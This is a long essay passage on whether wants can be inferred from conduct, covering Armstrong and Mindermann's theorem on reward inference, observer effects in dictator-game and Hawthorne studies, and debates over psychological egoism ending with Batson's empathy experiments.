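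They describe a person in three parts. A *policy*, π, specifies what he does in every possible situation. A *reward function*, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to how much he wants to perform each act in each situation. A *planner*, p, turns any reward function into a policy, so it includes his good sense and all his errors and biases. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with his policy if the planner turns that reward function into that policy, or p(R) = π.

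Armstrong and Mindermann prove the theorem below even for an observer who knows a person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. No real observer knows that much, and this one could learn nothing more by watching longer.

**Theorem 1.** For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

*Proof.* Let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given.

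They call the proof trivial, and it is, but it means that complete knowledge of what a person does rules out no account of what he wants. An observer might hope at least to say which wants are more probable. To do that he needs to know how probable the policy would be if the person had certain wants:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p),

where the sum runs over all the planners. He can't calculate this until he has decided how probable each planner is, and the policy doesn't tell him.

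### Coffee or tea

Suppose a woman always takes coffee when she can choose between coffee and tea. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct three compatible pairs from any policy, and the three pairs constructed from hers describe very different people.

| | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational coffee lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher reward |
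| Anti-rational coffee hater | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes coffee, whatever the rewards |

The second woman detests coffee but always fails to avoid it, and the third doesn't want anything, yet all three order the same drink every time.

Charging five pounds for the coffee would not tell us which of the three she is, because all three could switch to tea. The coffee lover would switch because she cares more about the money than about the coffee. The coffee hater would enjoy losing five pounds more than she dislikes coffee, so tea becomes the option she wants less, and she always takes that option. The creature of habit would switch because she has a habit of taking tea when coffee is expensive. Watching the woman smile as she drinks, or asking her what she likes, doesn't help either. Smiling and answering are also things she does, and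 the coffee hater's planner makes her smile at what she detests and say that she loves it.

We reject the second and third descriptions because they are absurd, not because they fail to fit what the woman does.

Davidson accepted that several accounts of a person might fit equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he compared them to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. The comparison works for accounts that already satisfy the principle of charity, but not for the accounts of the woman as a coffee lover and as a coffee hater, because someone who wanted to please her would bring a different drink depending on which account they believed.

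### How badly an assistant could do

Armstrong and Mindermann use *regret* to measure how much a person loses when an assistant misjudges her values. Regret is the difference between the best possible result, judged by what she really wants, and the result she gets. They use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the greatest regret possible.

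We can prove this for a single drink. Suppose an assistant serves coffee with probability q and tea otherwise. If the woman's reward is −1 for coffee and 1 for tea, the best possible result is 1, the assistant's average result is 1 − 2q, and its regret is the difference, 2q. If her rewards are reversed, its regret is 2(1 − q). These two regrets add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. The greatest possible regret is 2. An assistant that tosses a coin has a regret of 1 in both cases, which is half the maximum, while one that always serves coffee has a regret of 2 if the woman prefers tea.

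This guarantee covers only the worst case. An assistant that served coffee to people who always choose it would please nearly all of them. But to know that, the assistant would need to know that most people choose what they like, which is a fact about their planners.

Armstrong and Mindermann also discuss a more realistic mistake. A program shows a man a manipulative advertisement, he buys the product, and the program infers that he likes it. The advertisement may have given him a new want, which he acted on rationally, or it may have made him act against wants he already had and still has. His policy, which already includes what he does after seeing such advertisements, is compatible with both accounts. A program that assumed the first would count the manipulation as a service to him.

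### Why simpler explanations don't help

Scientists always have more hypotheses than their data can rule out, so they usually prefer simpler ones. We believe that the sun will keep rising, not that it will rise until next Tuesday and then stop, although both hypotheses fit every sunrise so far. We might naturally reject the hypothesis of the coffee hater for the same reason, since it seems so contrived.

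To test this idea, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. They prove, in their Proposition 7, that the three pairs from their recipe are always among the simplest that fit. The program for the simplest compatible pair will produce the policy if it is given a short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. A second instruction then turns the policy into any one of the three pairs. For the creature of habit, that instruction is to follow the policy whatever the rewards are, and to set all the rewards to 0. For the lover, it is to give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and to choose the highest. For the hater, it is to reverse the signs of those rewards and choose the lowest. So if the extra instructions have a total length of at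 most *c*, none of the three pairs needs a program more than *c* longer than the simplest pair's.

The lover seems a sensible account of the woman with the coffee only because we haven't seen her make a mistake. If she once put salt in her cup, thinking it was sugar, the recipe would give a reward of 1 to salted coffee, because it treats everything she does as exactly what she wanted.

Proposition 8 concerns sensible accounts, which allow for mistakes. The planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. If p and R are compatible with a policy, then so are −p and −R, because the two minus signs cancel. Adding the signs takes very little extra code, and adding them again brings back the original pair, so neither pair can be much longer than the other. Therefore, for every sensible account of a person, there is another about as simple on which he wants exactly the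 opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and suggest that the sensible account is more complex than the three pairs, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They call this a conjecture because nobody has defined "sensible" precisely, and they think anyone who did would probably have solved the whole problem. They argue that a sensible account has to contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, for example, the amount people were willing to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of what those people wanted would have to state how far the digits had misled each of them, and for which goods.

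This argument is incomplete, since the effects of the digits are already part of the policy. The sensible account is much more complex than the policy only if no short rule could separate people's errors from their wants. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people disagree about what counts as an error. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known gambling puzzle. Respondents disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention that philosophers and economists have long looked for such a rule without success. That is weaker evidence, since people have found many things only after a long search. But even if the conjecture is false, we can't tell the sensible account from its opposite by preferring the simpler one.

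### Does the result depend on how we measure simplicity, or on what we observe?

The length of a program depends on the language we write it in. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that we could invent a language in which the single character "0" stood for the sensible account of a person and every other account took pages. Their propositions hold only for languages in which the extra instructions are short, as they are in ordinary programming languages. Anyone who chose the invented language would already need to know the sensible account.

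Accounts that are about equally simple need not be about equally probable. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves the probability for each additional binary digit in the program, so an account ten digits longer than another is about a thousand times less probable. A preference for simplicity might therefore favour the coffee lover quite strongly over the coffee hater, or the reverse. But the outcome would depend on such things as whether the programming language has a shorter expression for "highest" or for "lowest", and we can hardly learn what the woman wants from that.

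The theorems also assume that we observe only what a person does. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe what we might learn by looking inside the person. In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, which will lose only if Bob holds the last two tens, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has inferred from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when she was likely to win or when she was likely to lose.

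That would settle the matter if the parts of the program did what their names suggested, but the parts of a brain don't come with names. Suppose a neuroscientist found some cells that responded more to coffee than to tea, and discovered that the woman always took whichever drink excited them more. This would be evidence against the idea that she is a creature of habit who doesn't compare the drinks at all. But the cells might register either how much she likes a drink or how much she dislikes it. If the neuroscientist concluded, naturally enough, that they registered liking because they lead the woman to drink, the neuroscientist would be assuming that people choose what they like. Lewis gave his interpreter every physical fact about Karl, including those about his brain, and still thought the interpreter needed principles.

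Lewis could say that the coffee hater was never a real possibility. If a state makes a woman seek out coffee, smile when she gets it and recommend it to her friends, then it isn't hatred of coffee, because that is not what "hatred" means. This seems right, and it makes the theorem less alarming, because we don't have to worry that people may secretly detest everything they pursue. But the meanings of words help much less with ordinary failures. A man who smokes twenty cigarettes a day and says he wants to stop may want the cigarettes more, and talk about stopping to please his wife. Or he may want more to stop, but fail. Both accounts make him fairly rational, and both use "want" correctly.

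### Is this Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"?

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", with the policy as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". This is misleading, because what a person wants is itself a fact. If the woman wants coffee, that is a fact about her, just as having toothache would be, and someone who knew it would still not know whether she ought to have coffee. The inference from her conduct to her wants goes from one fact to another. It fails because different hidden causes could have the same effects, a difficulty that historians and doctors meet all the time.

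The comparison works better for the planner. If we call a smoker's planner faulty, we mean that he chose worse than he should have, given what he wanted, and this is a judgement about how people ought to choose. Davidson calls decision theory "normative" for a similar reason. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same word for the assumptions that an observer has to add, but these seem to be of more than one kind. One is that people usually pick the drink they like, which is either a fact about people or part of what we mean by liking. Another is that it is irrational to let your social security number affect what you will pay for chocolate, which is a standard that someone could understand and reject.

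### Why people agree about what others want

If conduct fits every account of a person's wants, it may seem surprising that people so often agree about what others want. Anyone in the café would say that the woman likes coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the customers must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. This explains the agreement but doesn't show that the assumptions are correct, since people who shared a false assumption would agree too.

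The agreement also has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Both groups probably agreed that thirsty people want to drink. Given Davidson's principle of charity, we would expect agreement about such simple wants, but people could still disagree about other wants.

Hume would have questioned the claim that we learn none of this from observation, because he thought each of us knows some motives from our own case. The theorems don't cover this first-person evidence, because it isn't part of anybody's policy. It lets the woman rule out that she is the coffee hater. The coffee hater would behave as she does, so the other customers can rule this out only by assuming that she is like them.

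Armstrong and Mindermann hope to find the weakest assumptions that would let an observer learn the rest from conduct. An assumption that is too strong can lead to false conclusions. If a man left his umbrella at home on twenty wet mornings, a program built on the assumption that he was rational apart from random slips would infer that he liked getting wet.

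## Whether being studied changes what people do

So far we have assumed that an observer sees people behave as they normally would. The man with the ten pounds doesn't know that anyone is wondering about his motives. If he did, he might give more, or wait until the observer had gone. Hume worried about this only for philosophers who experiment on themselves, but economists and psychologists now routinely experiment on other people, who usually know they are being studied.

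### Kant's dissemblers

Immanuel Kant extended the worry to other people in *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798). Kant wrote that a person who notices someone trying to study him will either be embarrassed, and so unable to show himself as he really is, or dissemble, because he doesn't want to be known as he is. The two reactions could lead an investigator into opposite mistakes. An embarrassed man might hurry past a beggar he would otherwise have given to, while a dissembler would probably give, since he would like to look generous. So we can't correct for the observer's effect just by assuming that people are a little worse than they seem.

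Kant thought that studying oneself was no easier, especially when it came to strong emotions. We don't observe ourselves while our incentives are active, and by the time we do, they are at rest. An angry man, for example, examines his anger only once he has calmed down. Kant recommended history, biography and even plays and novels as aids, because he thought Molière's characters, though exaggerated in degree, must be true to human nature in kind. We might learn from a comedy about a miser what avarice is like, but not how common it is.

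Kant offered no evidence of how often people dissemble or how much difference it makes. Finding out would require an experiment that varies how closely people are watched.

### Mill's two nations

John Stuart Mill doubted that experiments could teach us much about society, mainly because we can rarely find cases that differ in only one respect, not because being studied embarrasses people. In an essay of 1836, reprinted in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy*, he pointed out that we can't try out forms of government on a small scale in a laboratory. To discover by experiment whether restricting trade makes a nation richer, we would need two nations alike in everything except trade policy, and we will never find them. He thought experiments on individuals were more promising but usually had the same problem. We can try a method of education on many children, but we can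 hardly ever be certain that two of them differ in nothing else.

Mill proposed to begin with the causes instead. We can learn what people desire, and what those desires lead them to do, mainly by looking into ourselves and allowing for how others differ from us. We can then work out how people with such desires would act in given circumstances. Mill thought we could use this method to tell that an absolute king would probably abuse his power, even if there had never been one. Political economy, as he described it, works out what would happen if people always sought the most wealth for the least labour, although no economist believes that they do. Before applying the result to a real case, we have to allow for other motives and circumstances, which Mill called "disturbing causes" and compared to friction in mechanics. Finally, we compare our prediction with what happened, because a mismatch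 may be the only sign that we have overlooked something.

This method relies on adding up the effects of separate causes. Mill, in *A System of Logic*, says that the effect of any set of social circumstances is exactly the sum of the effects each would have alone. Motives don't always combine this way. A man might carry a stranger's shopping upstairs out of kindness or for five pounds, but if she offers him five pounds when he is already doing it out of kindness, he may be offended. The method also takes its starting points from introspection, which Kant had given reasons to distrust.

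Experimenters later got around Mill's obstacle by assigning people to different conditions at random, instead of looking for two cases that are alike in every other respect. If a coin toss decides which of two hundred men will meet a beggar alone and which will meet him in company, the two groups will probably include similar numbers of rich men and men in a hurry. Differences nobody has thought of will probably be balanced too. This doesn't help with nations, because there are too few of them and they won't set their trade policy at random. It doesn't answer Kant either, since the men in both groups may be pretending.

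### Ten dollars in an envelope

Economists have looked for such distortions in the *dictator game*, in which one person, the dictator, decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. Andreoni and Miller's students played a version of it when they divided their tokens. Unlike in the ultimatum game, the stranger can't refuse the offer, so the dictator has no financial reason to give anything. Yet List (2007) reports in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* that usually more than 60 per cent of dictators give something, and that the average gift is about a fifth of the money.

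In most of these experiments the dictator and the stranger never learn each other's identity, but the experimenter knows what each dictator gave. *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, 1994) describes a version in which not even the experimenter could know. Each session used fourteen envelopes. Twelve held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two held twenty blank slips. Each dictator took an envelope to the back of the room, opened it inside a large cardboard box, and kept any ten of the twenty pieces of paper, so all the envelopes felt equally thick when they came back. A stranger who found only blank slips couldn't tell whether the dictator had had any money to give.

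Two-thirds of the 36 dictators who had money gave none of it, and only four gave three dollars or more. In earlier experiments without this privacy, about a fifth of dictators gave at least four dollars out of ten. Hoffman and colleagues call the one dictator who gave nine dollars "enigmatic", but nine dollars was also one of the two examples in their instructions. They concluded that people give in such games mainly because they care what others will think. They predicted that truly anonymous gifts would be rare outside the laboratory too, and noted that churches pass the collection plate in public.

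*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) reports a different explanation, suggested by the economist George Loewenstein. People may have inferred what the researchers expected from the elaborate privacy itself. Someone who has to open an envelope of cash inside a box, so that nobody will ever know what he took, might reasonably conclude that he is supposed to take it. In that case the experiment would have replaced one influence of the experimenter with another.

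Later studies make the effect of privacy look smaller. Hoffman, McCabe and Vernon Smith compared four degrees of it, from the sealed envelopes to a version in which the dictator handed the experimenter a form and collected the money in person. According to EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games*, gifts tended to grow as privacy weakened, but most of the differences between versions were not statistically significant. Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002), in *Hardnose the Dictator*, note that about 40 per cent of dictators still shared their money under complete anonymity. De Quidt and colleagues compared Hoffman's two studies with two other studies of anonymity and one, in Sierra Leone, that varied whether a white foreigner was present. The average effect on giving across the five was about 21 per cent, and Hoffman's studies found the largest effects. People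 probably do give more when the experimenter knows what they gave, but some give even when the experimenter can't know.

### When the dictator can also take

List varied what dictators could do and kept what the experimenter knew the same. Students at the University of Maryland received five dollars each, and the dictators received five more. Some dictators could only give money to a stranger. Others could also take money from the stranger, one dollar in one version and up to five in another. In a final version, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

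| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| The same, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

A player in a dictator game who gives away a dollar he could have kept seems to care how the money is divided. According to the leading economic theories of such concerns, he gives until he reaches the division he likes best. He should then give the same dollar when he could also take one, because taking would leave him further from that division. But when taking was allowed, about half of the people who would otherwise have given evidently did not give the same amount. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, also found that the chance to take a partner's money could reverse people's generosity, and concluded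 that the gifts were probably an artefact of the experiment.

Later experiments have reproduced the result. Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, report that the proportion who gave fell from 74 to 34 per cent in a 2013 replication by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues. In Abraham and Krčál's own experiment, with students in the Czech city of Brno, it fell from 64 to 42 per cent. They suspected that people would behave more consistently in a more realistic situation, so in another version the strangers chose whether to take part, as someone in need chooses whether to ask for help. The proportion of givers then fell only from 50 to 43 per cent. But with fewer than forty dictators in each group, they could not show statistically that the strangers' choice had caused the smaller fall.

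List thinks that people infer what is expected of them from the options they are given. In the ordinary game, a person in authority has handed the dictator some money and asked whether he would like to share it, and giving nothing is the most selfish thing he can do. When he can also take the stranger's money, giving nothing looks quite decent. Abraham and Krčál's results support this. Dictators who could only give money believed the strangers expected to receive about 25 units of the laboratory's currency, while those who could also take money believed the strangers expected to lose about 17.

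Sen's dinner guest was responding to a similar expectation when she left the last apple in the basket. Her politeness was real, and people often respond to expectations outside laboratories, as when a beggar holds out his hand. So the dictators' generosity may also have been sincere, even though List's results show that we can't infer how much a person cares about strangers from the amount he gives in one such game.

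The dictator game is also an odd situation. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* points out that anyone carrying cash could split it with a stranger in the street on any day, and that hardly anyone does. In the game, a dictator who gives nothing has come to a laboratory and read a page of instructions, and then takes no action.

### The lights at Hawthorne

When people change their behaviour because someone is studying them, social scientists call this the *Hawthorne effect*. The name comes from the Hawthorne works, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers there varied the lighting in rooms where women assembled switches and wound coils. According to textbooks, output rose with every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because the women were responding to the attention.

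Nobody had properly analysed the figures, and most scholars believed they were lost. Levitt and List (2011) found them and, in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, describe the famous pattern as "entirely fictional". An earlier version of their paper shows how the mistake could have arisen. The engineers always changed the lights on a Sunday, so the women first worked under the new lighting on Monday morning. Output jumped on those Mondays compared with the days before, but it jumped just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because the women always produced very little on Saturdays.

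The longer trends are also ambiguous. In the first year, output rose by about 10 per cent in all three rooms and fell when the experiments stopped for the summer. In the second year, the engineers continued the experiments in only one room, but output rose in all three and fell again the next summer. Levitt and List estimate that, over the whole period, output was 3 to 4 per cent higher while experiments were under way. That difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room and the same month.

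A cleverer test compared the effects of lamplight and daylight. The women knew that the engineers controlled the lamps but not the daylight. If they were responding to the experiment, their output should have responded more to changes in the lamps than to changes in daylight. It did, but the effect was small, and a typical change in the lamps raised output by less than 1 per cent.

This evidence is a poor basis for a general law about observation, but it doesn't disprove one either, because someone went on recording output in the two rooms where the experiments had stopped. If the women there felt watched too, Levitt and List were comparing one observed group with another.

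### Doing the researchers a favour

Participants in a study may also try to work out what the researchers hope to find, and then help them find it. Psychologists and economists call this an *experimenter demand effect*. It is hard to detect because researchers don't know what each participant has guessed. De Quidt and colleagues solved this problem by telling participants what result they expected. In seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and eleven standard tasks, including the dictator game, they told some people that they expected them to give (or work, or invest) more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less.

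On average, the two groups' choices differed by 0.13 standard deviations. If choices follow a bell curve, the average person in the higher group would be at about the 55th percentile of the lower one. De Quidt and colleagues argue that the accidental hints in most experiments are weaker than an open statement like this, and so distort the results less. They also tried a much stronger message, telling people they would "do us a favor" by doing more, or less, than they normally would. This widened the gap to 0.6 standard deviations, which would put the average person in the higher group at about the 73rd percentile of the lower one. When the same people were tested with and without this request, about 65 per cent moved in the requested direction, 30 per cent didn't change, and 5 per cent did the opposite.

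Dictators were among the easiest people to influence. They gave 17 per cent less when the researchers said they expected less than when they said they expected more. When the researchers asked for less or more as a favour, the difference was 42 per cent. Other findings were more robust. In one task, people earned points by pressing two keys in turn for ten minutes, and those who received a cent for every hundred points worked harder than those who received nothing. To test whether a wish to please could explain this, de Quidt and colleagues asked some paid people to do less and some unpaid people to do more. The paid people still worked harder.

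So Kant was right that people adjust their conduct for an observer, but the adjustment is usually modest and varies from task to task. But the participants were alone at their computers, and might have tried harder to please a researcher in the same room. De Quidt and colleagues also measured only the desire to give researchers the result they want, whereas Kant's dissembler wants to look good whatever the researcher hopes to find. Telling him that the researcher expects a small gift may make it easier for him to keep the money.

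### Levitt and List against Camerer

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, argue that a person's choices depend not just on the money at stake but also on how closely other people are watching, the context of the decision, and how the experimenter selected the participants and the task. If any of these differs between the laboratory and ordinary life, people may behave differently. Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics* quotes Levitt as saying that he would be more generous in church if the Pope were passing round the hat. Levitt and List also expect people to care relatively less about doing the right thing as the sums get larger. Most experiments involve small sums, so they may make people look kinder than they are when more is at stake.

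List had already compared the two settings directly by studying sports-card dealers. Dealers who knew they were in an experiment gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, as if to repay their generosity. When List sent buyers to dealers who took them for ordinary customers, the dealers did this much less, particularly if they were from out of town and had no local reputation to protect.

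The economist Colin Camerer replied that Levitt and List had judged experiments by the wrong standard, because most experimenters want to test general theories of how people respond to incentives, rules and information, not to reproduce a particular market. He also argued that people are watched in ordinary life, since workers have supervisors and shopkeepers have regular customers. Among studies that closely matched a laboratory task to an outside setting, he found no replicated case in which the laboratory results failed to generalize to that setting. He re-examined List's figures for the card dealers and thought the evidence of a difference was weak.

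Camerer is right that people are also observed outside laboratories. His defence works best for a theory about how people respond to a change, such as the theory that they work harder when someone pays them. It helps less if we want to know how much people care about strangers, because then the level of giving matters, and the amount that List's dictators gave changed drastically when they had one more option.

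### Experiments that nobody notices

Researchers can avoid making people self-conscious by studying them without their knowledge. In a *natural field experiment*, they vary people's circumstances at random in the course of ordinary business, as List did when he sent buyers to unsuspecting dealers. In a *natural experiment*, the variation comes from something other than the researchers, such as a lottery, a new law or the weather. The daylight at Hawthorne was a small example. A much larger one began in 1969, when the United States government drew birthdays at random to decide which young men it would call up first for the Vietnam War. Economists later compared the earnings of men with early and late numbers. The draw had made the two groups alike on average, which Mill's two nations could never be, and the men weren't acting with a study in mind.

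De Quidt and colleagues note that researchers can turn only a limited set of studies into natural field experiments. They can't secretly change someone's childhood, for example, and deceiving people without their consent is often wrong. In natural experiments, researchers have to accept whatever chance or policy has varied, which may be more than one thing. Some men with early draft numbers stayed at college to avoid the army, so men with early and late numbers came to differ in education as well as in military service.

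Hume wanted to take his cases "as they appear in the common course of the world", including people's behaviour in company, so he can't have meant that conduct is natural only when nobody is watching. The man's colleague is part of that common course, unlike a researcher with a clipboard. By this standard, a good field experiment gives Hume nearly everything he asked for, because the person deciding has as little reason to premeditate as a stranger who meets an actor dressed as a beggar.

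Natural experiments fit Hume's words even better, because nobody arranges anything for the study. They resemble the comparisons he recommended between cases collected from ordinary life, except that chance helps make the cases comparable.

Conduct unaffected by study is not always the best guide to what a person values. Suppose a man gives to beggars when he thinks someone may be watching and walks past when he is sure he is alone. He may care only about his reputation. Or he may sincerely believe that he ought to give, but be lazy about it unless an observer reminds him of his own standards. In the second case, he acts more in line with his values when he feels watched. A hidden researcher could establish how often he gives in each situation, but would have to come out of hiding to ask him what he thinks he ought to do.

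## Whether experiments can separate motives behind the same act

To find out whether a man gives to a beggar for the beggar's sake, researchers have to put people in situations where different motives would lead to different acts. They have tried this most thoroughly on the old question of whether people ever help others for any reason other than their own benefit.

### Is every act selfish at bottom?

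Hobbes, who gave the old man sixpence, wrote in *Leviathan* that "no man giveth but with intention of good to himself". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* counts him among the few major philosophers who explicitly held that all our ultimate ends are self-interested. Hume called this view the selfish hypothesis. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) quotes a version of it from the French writer La Rochefoucauld, who said that even the most disinterested love is "but a kind of bargain".

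People can be sincere even if the hypothesis is true. In *Of Self-love*, the second appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume has only contempt for the claim that all friendship is a cheat, but he takes more seriously the philosophers who think that a sincere friend may, without knowing it, seek only his own gratification. These philosophers can still tell good people from bad, because self-love leads only some people to care about others. Hume thinks the dispute matters to the science of human nature, but less to morality than people suppose.

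An egoist of this kind can explain acts of kindness as self-interested. In a story that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, Abraham Lincoln was arguing that everyone is selfish when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. His companion thought the rescue disproved his claim, but Lincoln replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. In-Mind's *Altruism* applies the same reasoning to soldiers who throw themselves on grenades, since they may have wanted to escape guilt, or to win admiration or a reward in the afterlife.

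Some people defend the hypothesis by pointing out that everyone acts on his own desires. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman who published a set of sermons in 1726, saw that this defense makes the hypothesis true by definition and therefore uninteresting. The man with the ten pounds may have a desire of his own that the beggar should eat.

The hypothesis could also be false even if nobody were kind. Someone bent on revenge may want his enemy to suffer even if he gains nothing by it. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a madman whose ultimate end was for chimpanzees to hold a tea party in a cathedral. So an experiment that rules out selfishness does not by itself establish *altruism*, which in this debate means wanting another person's good as an ultimate end.

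### Hume's case against the selfish hypothesis

Hume begins by noting that benevolence and gratitude seem to have their own causes and effects, and that ordinary language distinguishes them from the selfish passions. He thinks we should accept this distinction until someone shows that they are really forms of self-love, and he says every attempt has failed. We would need some evidence before concluding that a woman nursing her sick friend doesn't care about her, so this is a reasonable place to start, but it doesn't settle the question. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, think we have "no business taking common sense at face value" when a question is empirical.

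Hume next argues that nobody is likely to find a better account. In physics the true cause is often surprising, but in the study of the passions he thinks "the simplest and most obvious cause" is probably right, because refined reasoning doesn't stir our feelings. He compares the alternative to supposing that the tiny wheels of a watch could move a loaded waggon. This argument works against an egoist who thinks that a grieving man has calculated what he will lose by his friend's death. It doesn't work against Hobbes, who gave the simple explanation that giving had eased his own pain. Hume also admits that when our motives are mixed, vanity often hides the main one from us, so the obvious motive may just be the one we would like to have.

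Hume blames the selfish hypothesis on a "love of simplicity", although in the *Treatise* he had told philosophers to explain everything from the fewest causes they could. He then says his own view is simpler. Simplicity evidently can't decide between the two views, because an egoist needs fewer kinds of ultimate end but a longer explanation of how we come to help anyone.

Hume also argues from animals. They are kind to each other and to us, and nobody suspects them of pretending or of calculating their interests. If we allow them disinterested kindness, it would be odd to deny it to people. But a dog may lick a whimpering child because the noise upsets the dog. Psychologists have since made a similar argument from very young children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes experiments in which Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that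 eighteen-month-olds would cross a room, unasked, to pick up a clothespin that an adult had dropped, even if they had to leave a new toy. Children of that age probably don't manage their reputations, but they may have learned that adults smile at them when they help.

Hume's best example is a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child, then dies of grief when the child's death frees her from nursing. If she had wanted only an end to the nursing, she would have felt relieved. An egoist has to find some other benefit she wanted, such as the pleasure of the child's company or escape from grief. But it is hard to see why she would grieve so much unless she already cared about the child.

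### The pleasure of getting what we want

Hume turns this thought into a general argument. "If I have no vanity, I take no delight in praise," he writes. A person who enjoys praise must already have wanted it, so he can't have wanted it only for the enjoyment. Benevolence may work the same way. We want a friend to be happy, so we are pleased when he is, and from then on we pursue his happiness both for his sake and for our own pleasure. Butler had made the same point twenty-five years earlier, remarking that without an appetite for food, we would enjoy eating no more than swallowing a stone.

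The philosopher C. D. Broad thought that Butler had killed the selfish hypothesis. Sober and Wilson think that he missed it. An egoist can agree that we want food before we enjoy it, and still hold that a more basic desire lies behind the desire for food:

desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure.

This reply works better for some pleasures than for others. A child enjoys sugar the first time he tastes it, without having wanted it, and may later want it for the pleasure. But a man enjoys his enemy's humiliation only because he wanted it. He can't have first wanted it for the pleasure, because without the desire he would have had no pleasure to look forward to. Hume adds that vengeful people knowingly sacrifice their own ease and safety.

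So the argument makes it doubtful that pleasure is the only thing people want for its own sake. It doesn't establish that anyone is kind. Hume claims only that we can easily conceive of benevolence working as revenge does. But the argument does show that if the man walks away from the beggar feeling pleased, we can't infer, as people often do, that he gave in order to feel pleased. He may be pleased because he wanted the beggar to eat, and now the beggar can.

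Sober and Wilson make an argument like Hume's remark about the waggon. A parent who wanted only pleasure would look after his child only while he believed that nothing else would please him more. Natural selection would probably have favoured parents who simply want their children to be well, because their care doesn't depend on that belief. Philosophers including Stich, Doris and Roedder, in *Altruism* (2010), have disputed this. A baby's crying might be so unpleasant that even a parent who wanted only quiet would reliably pick the baby up.

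### Kant's doubt

Hume was content with the most probable explanation. Kant argued in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that experience cannot establish "with complete certainty" even one case in which someone did right purely out of duty. Even if we examine ourselves as closely as we can and find no other motive strong enough to have moved us, a secret impulse of self-love may still have been the real cause.

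Kant was writing about duty, and he would not have counted a gift made out of pity as an act of duty. But the same doubt applies to pity. The doubt didn't threaten his moral theory, because he thought we can know our duty through reason whether or not anyone has ever acted on it. It is a more serious problem for an observer who wants to know what people care about.

Kant seems to be right that we can't be certain of people's motives or identify them in single cases, but psychologists can compare groups. If people who feel pity keep helping even when they could end their own discomfort more easily by leaving, then something other than a desire for relief probably moved some of them, although nobody could say which ones.

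### Elaine and the electric shocks

The American psychologist Daniel Batson built a long series of experiments on this idea. They tested the *empathy-altruism hypothesis*, which holds that when we feel empathy for someone in need, we come to want that person's good as an ultimate end (Batson and Shaw, *Evidence for Altruism*, 1991). Batson uses "empathy" for warm feelings such as compassion and tenderness, which Hume would have called pity. He distinguishes them from personal distress, the alarm or anxiety we may also feel when we see someone suffer.

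Egoists also expect people who feel pity to help more often. If pity is painful, a person can stop the pain by helping or by walking away, as Hobbes could have done. A person who wants only relief should do whichever is easier, but leaving achieves nothing for a person who wants the sufferer to be better off. Batson therefore varied both how much pity people felt and how easily they could leave.

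In the best-known of these experiments, which Batson and four colleagues published in 1981, students watched a young woman called Elaine receive electric shocks at random while she worked at a task. They thought they were watching her live, but they were watching a recording of an actress. After the second trial, Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks. The researchers then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

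Half the students knew they could leave if they refused, while the others would have to watch eight more trials. To vary the students' pity, the researchers also showed them a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. For half of them, her values and interests closely matched their own, and for the rest they were very different. Each of the four groups had eleven students.

| | Helping expected if people want relief | Helping expected if pity is altruistic | Agreed to take the shocks |
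|---|---|---|---|
| Little pity, easy to leave | Low | Low | 18% |
| Little pity, hard to leave | High | High | 64% |
| Strong pity, easy to leave | Low | High | 91% |
| Strong pity, hard to leave | High | High | 82% |

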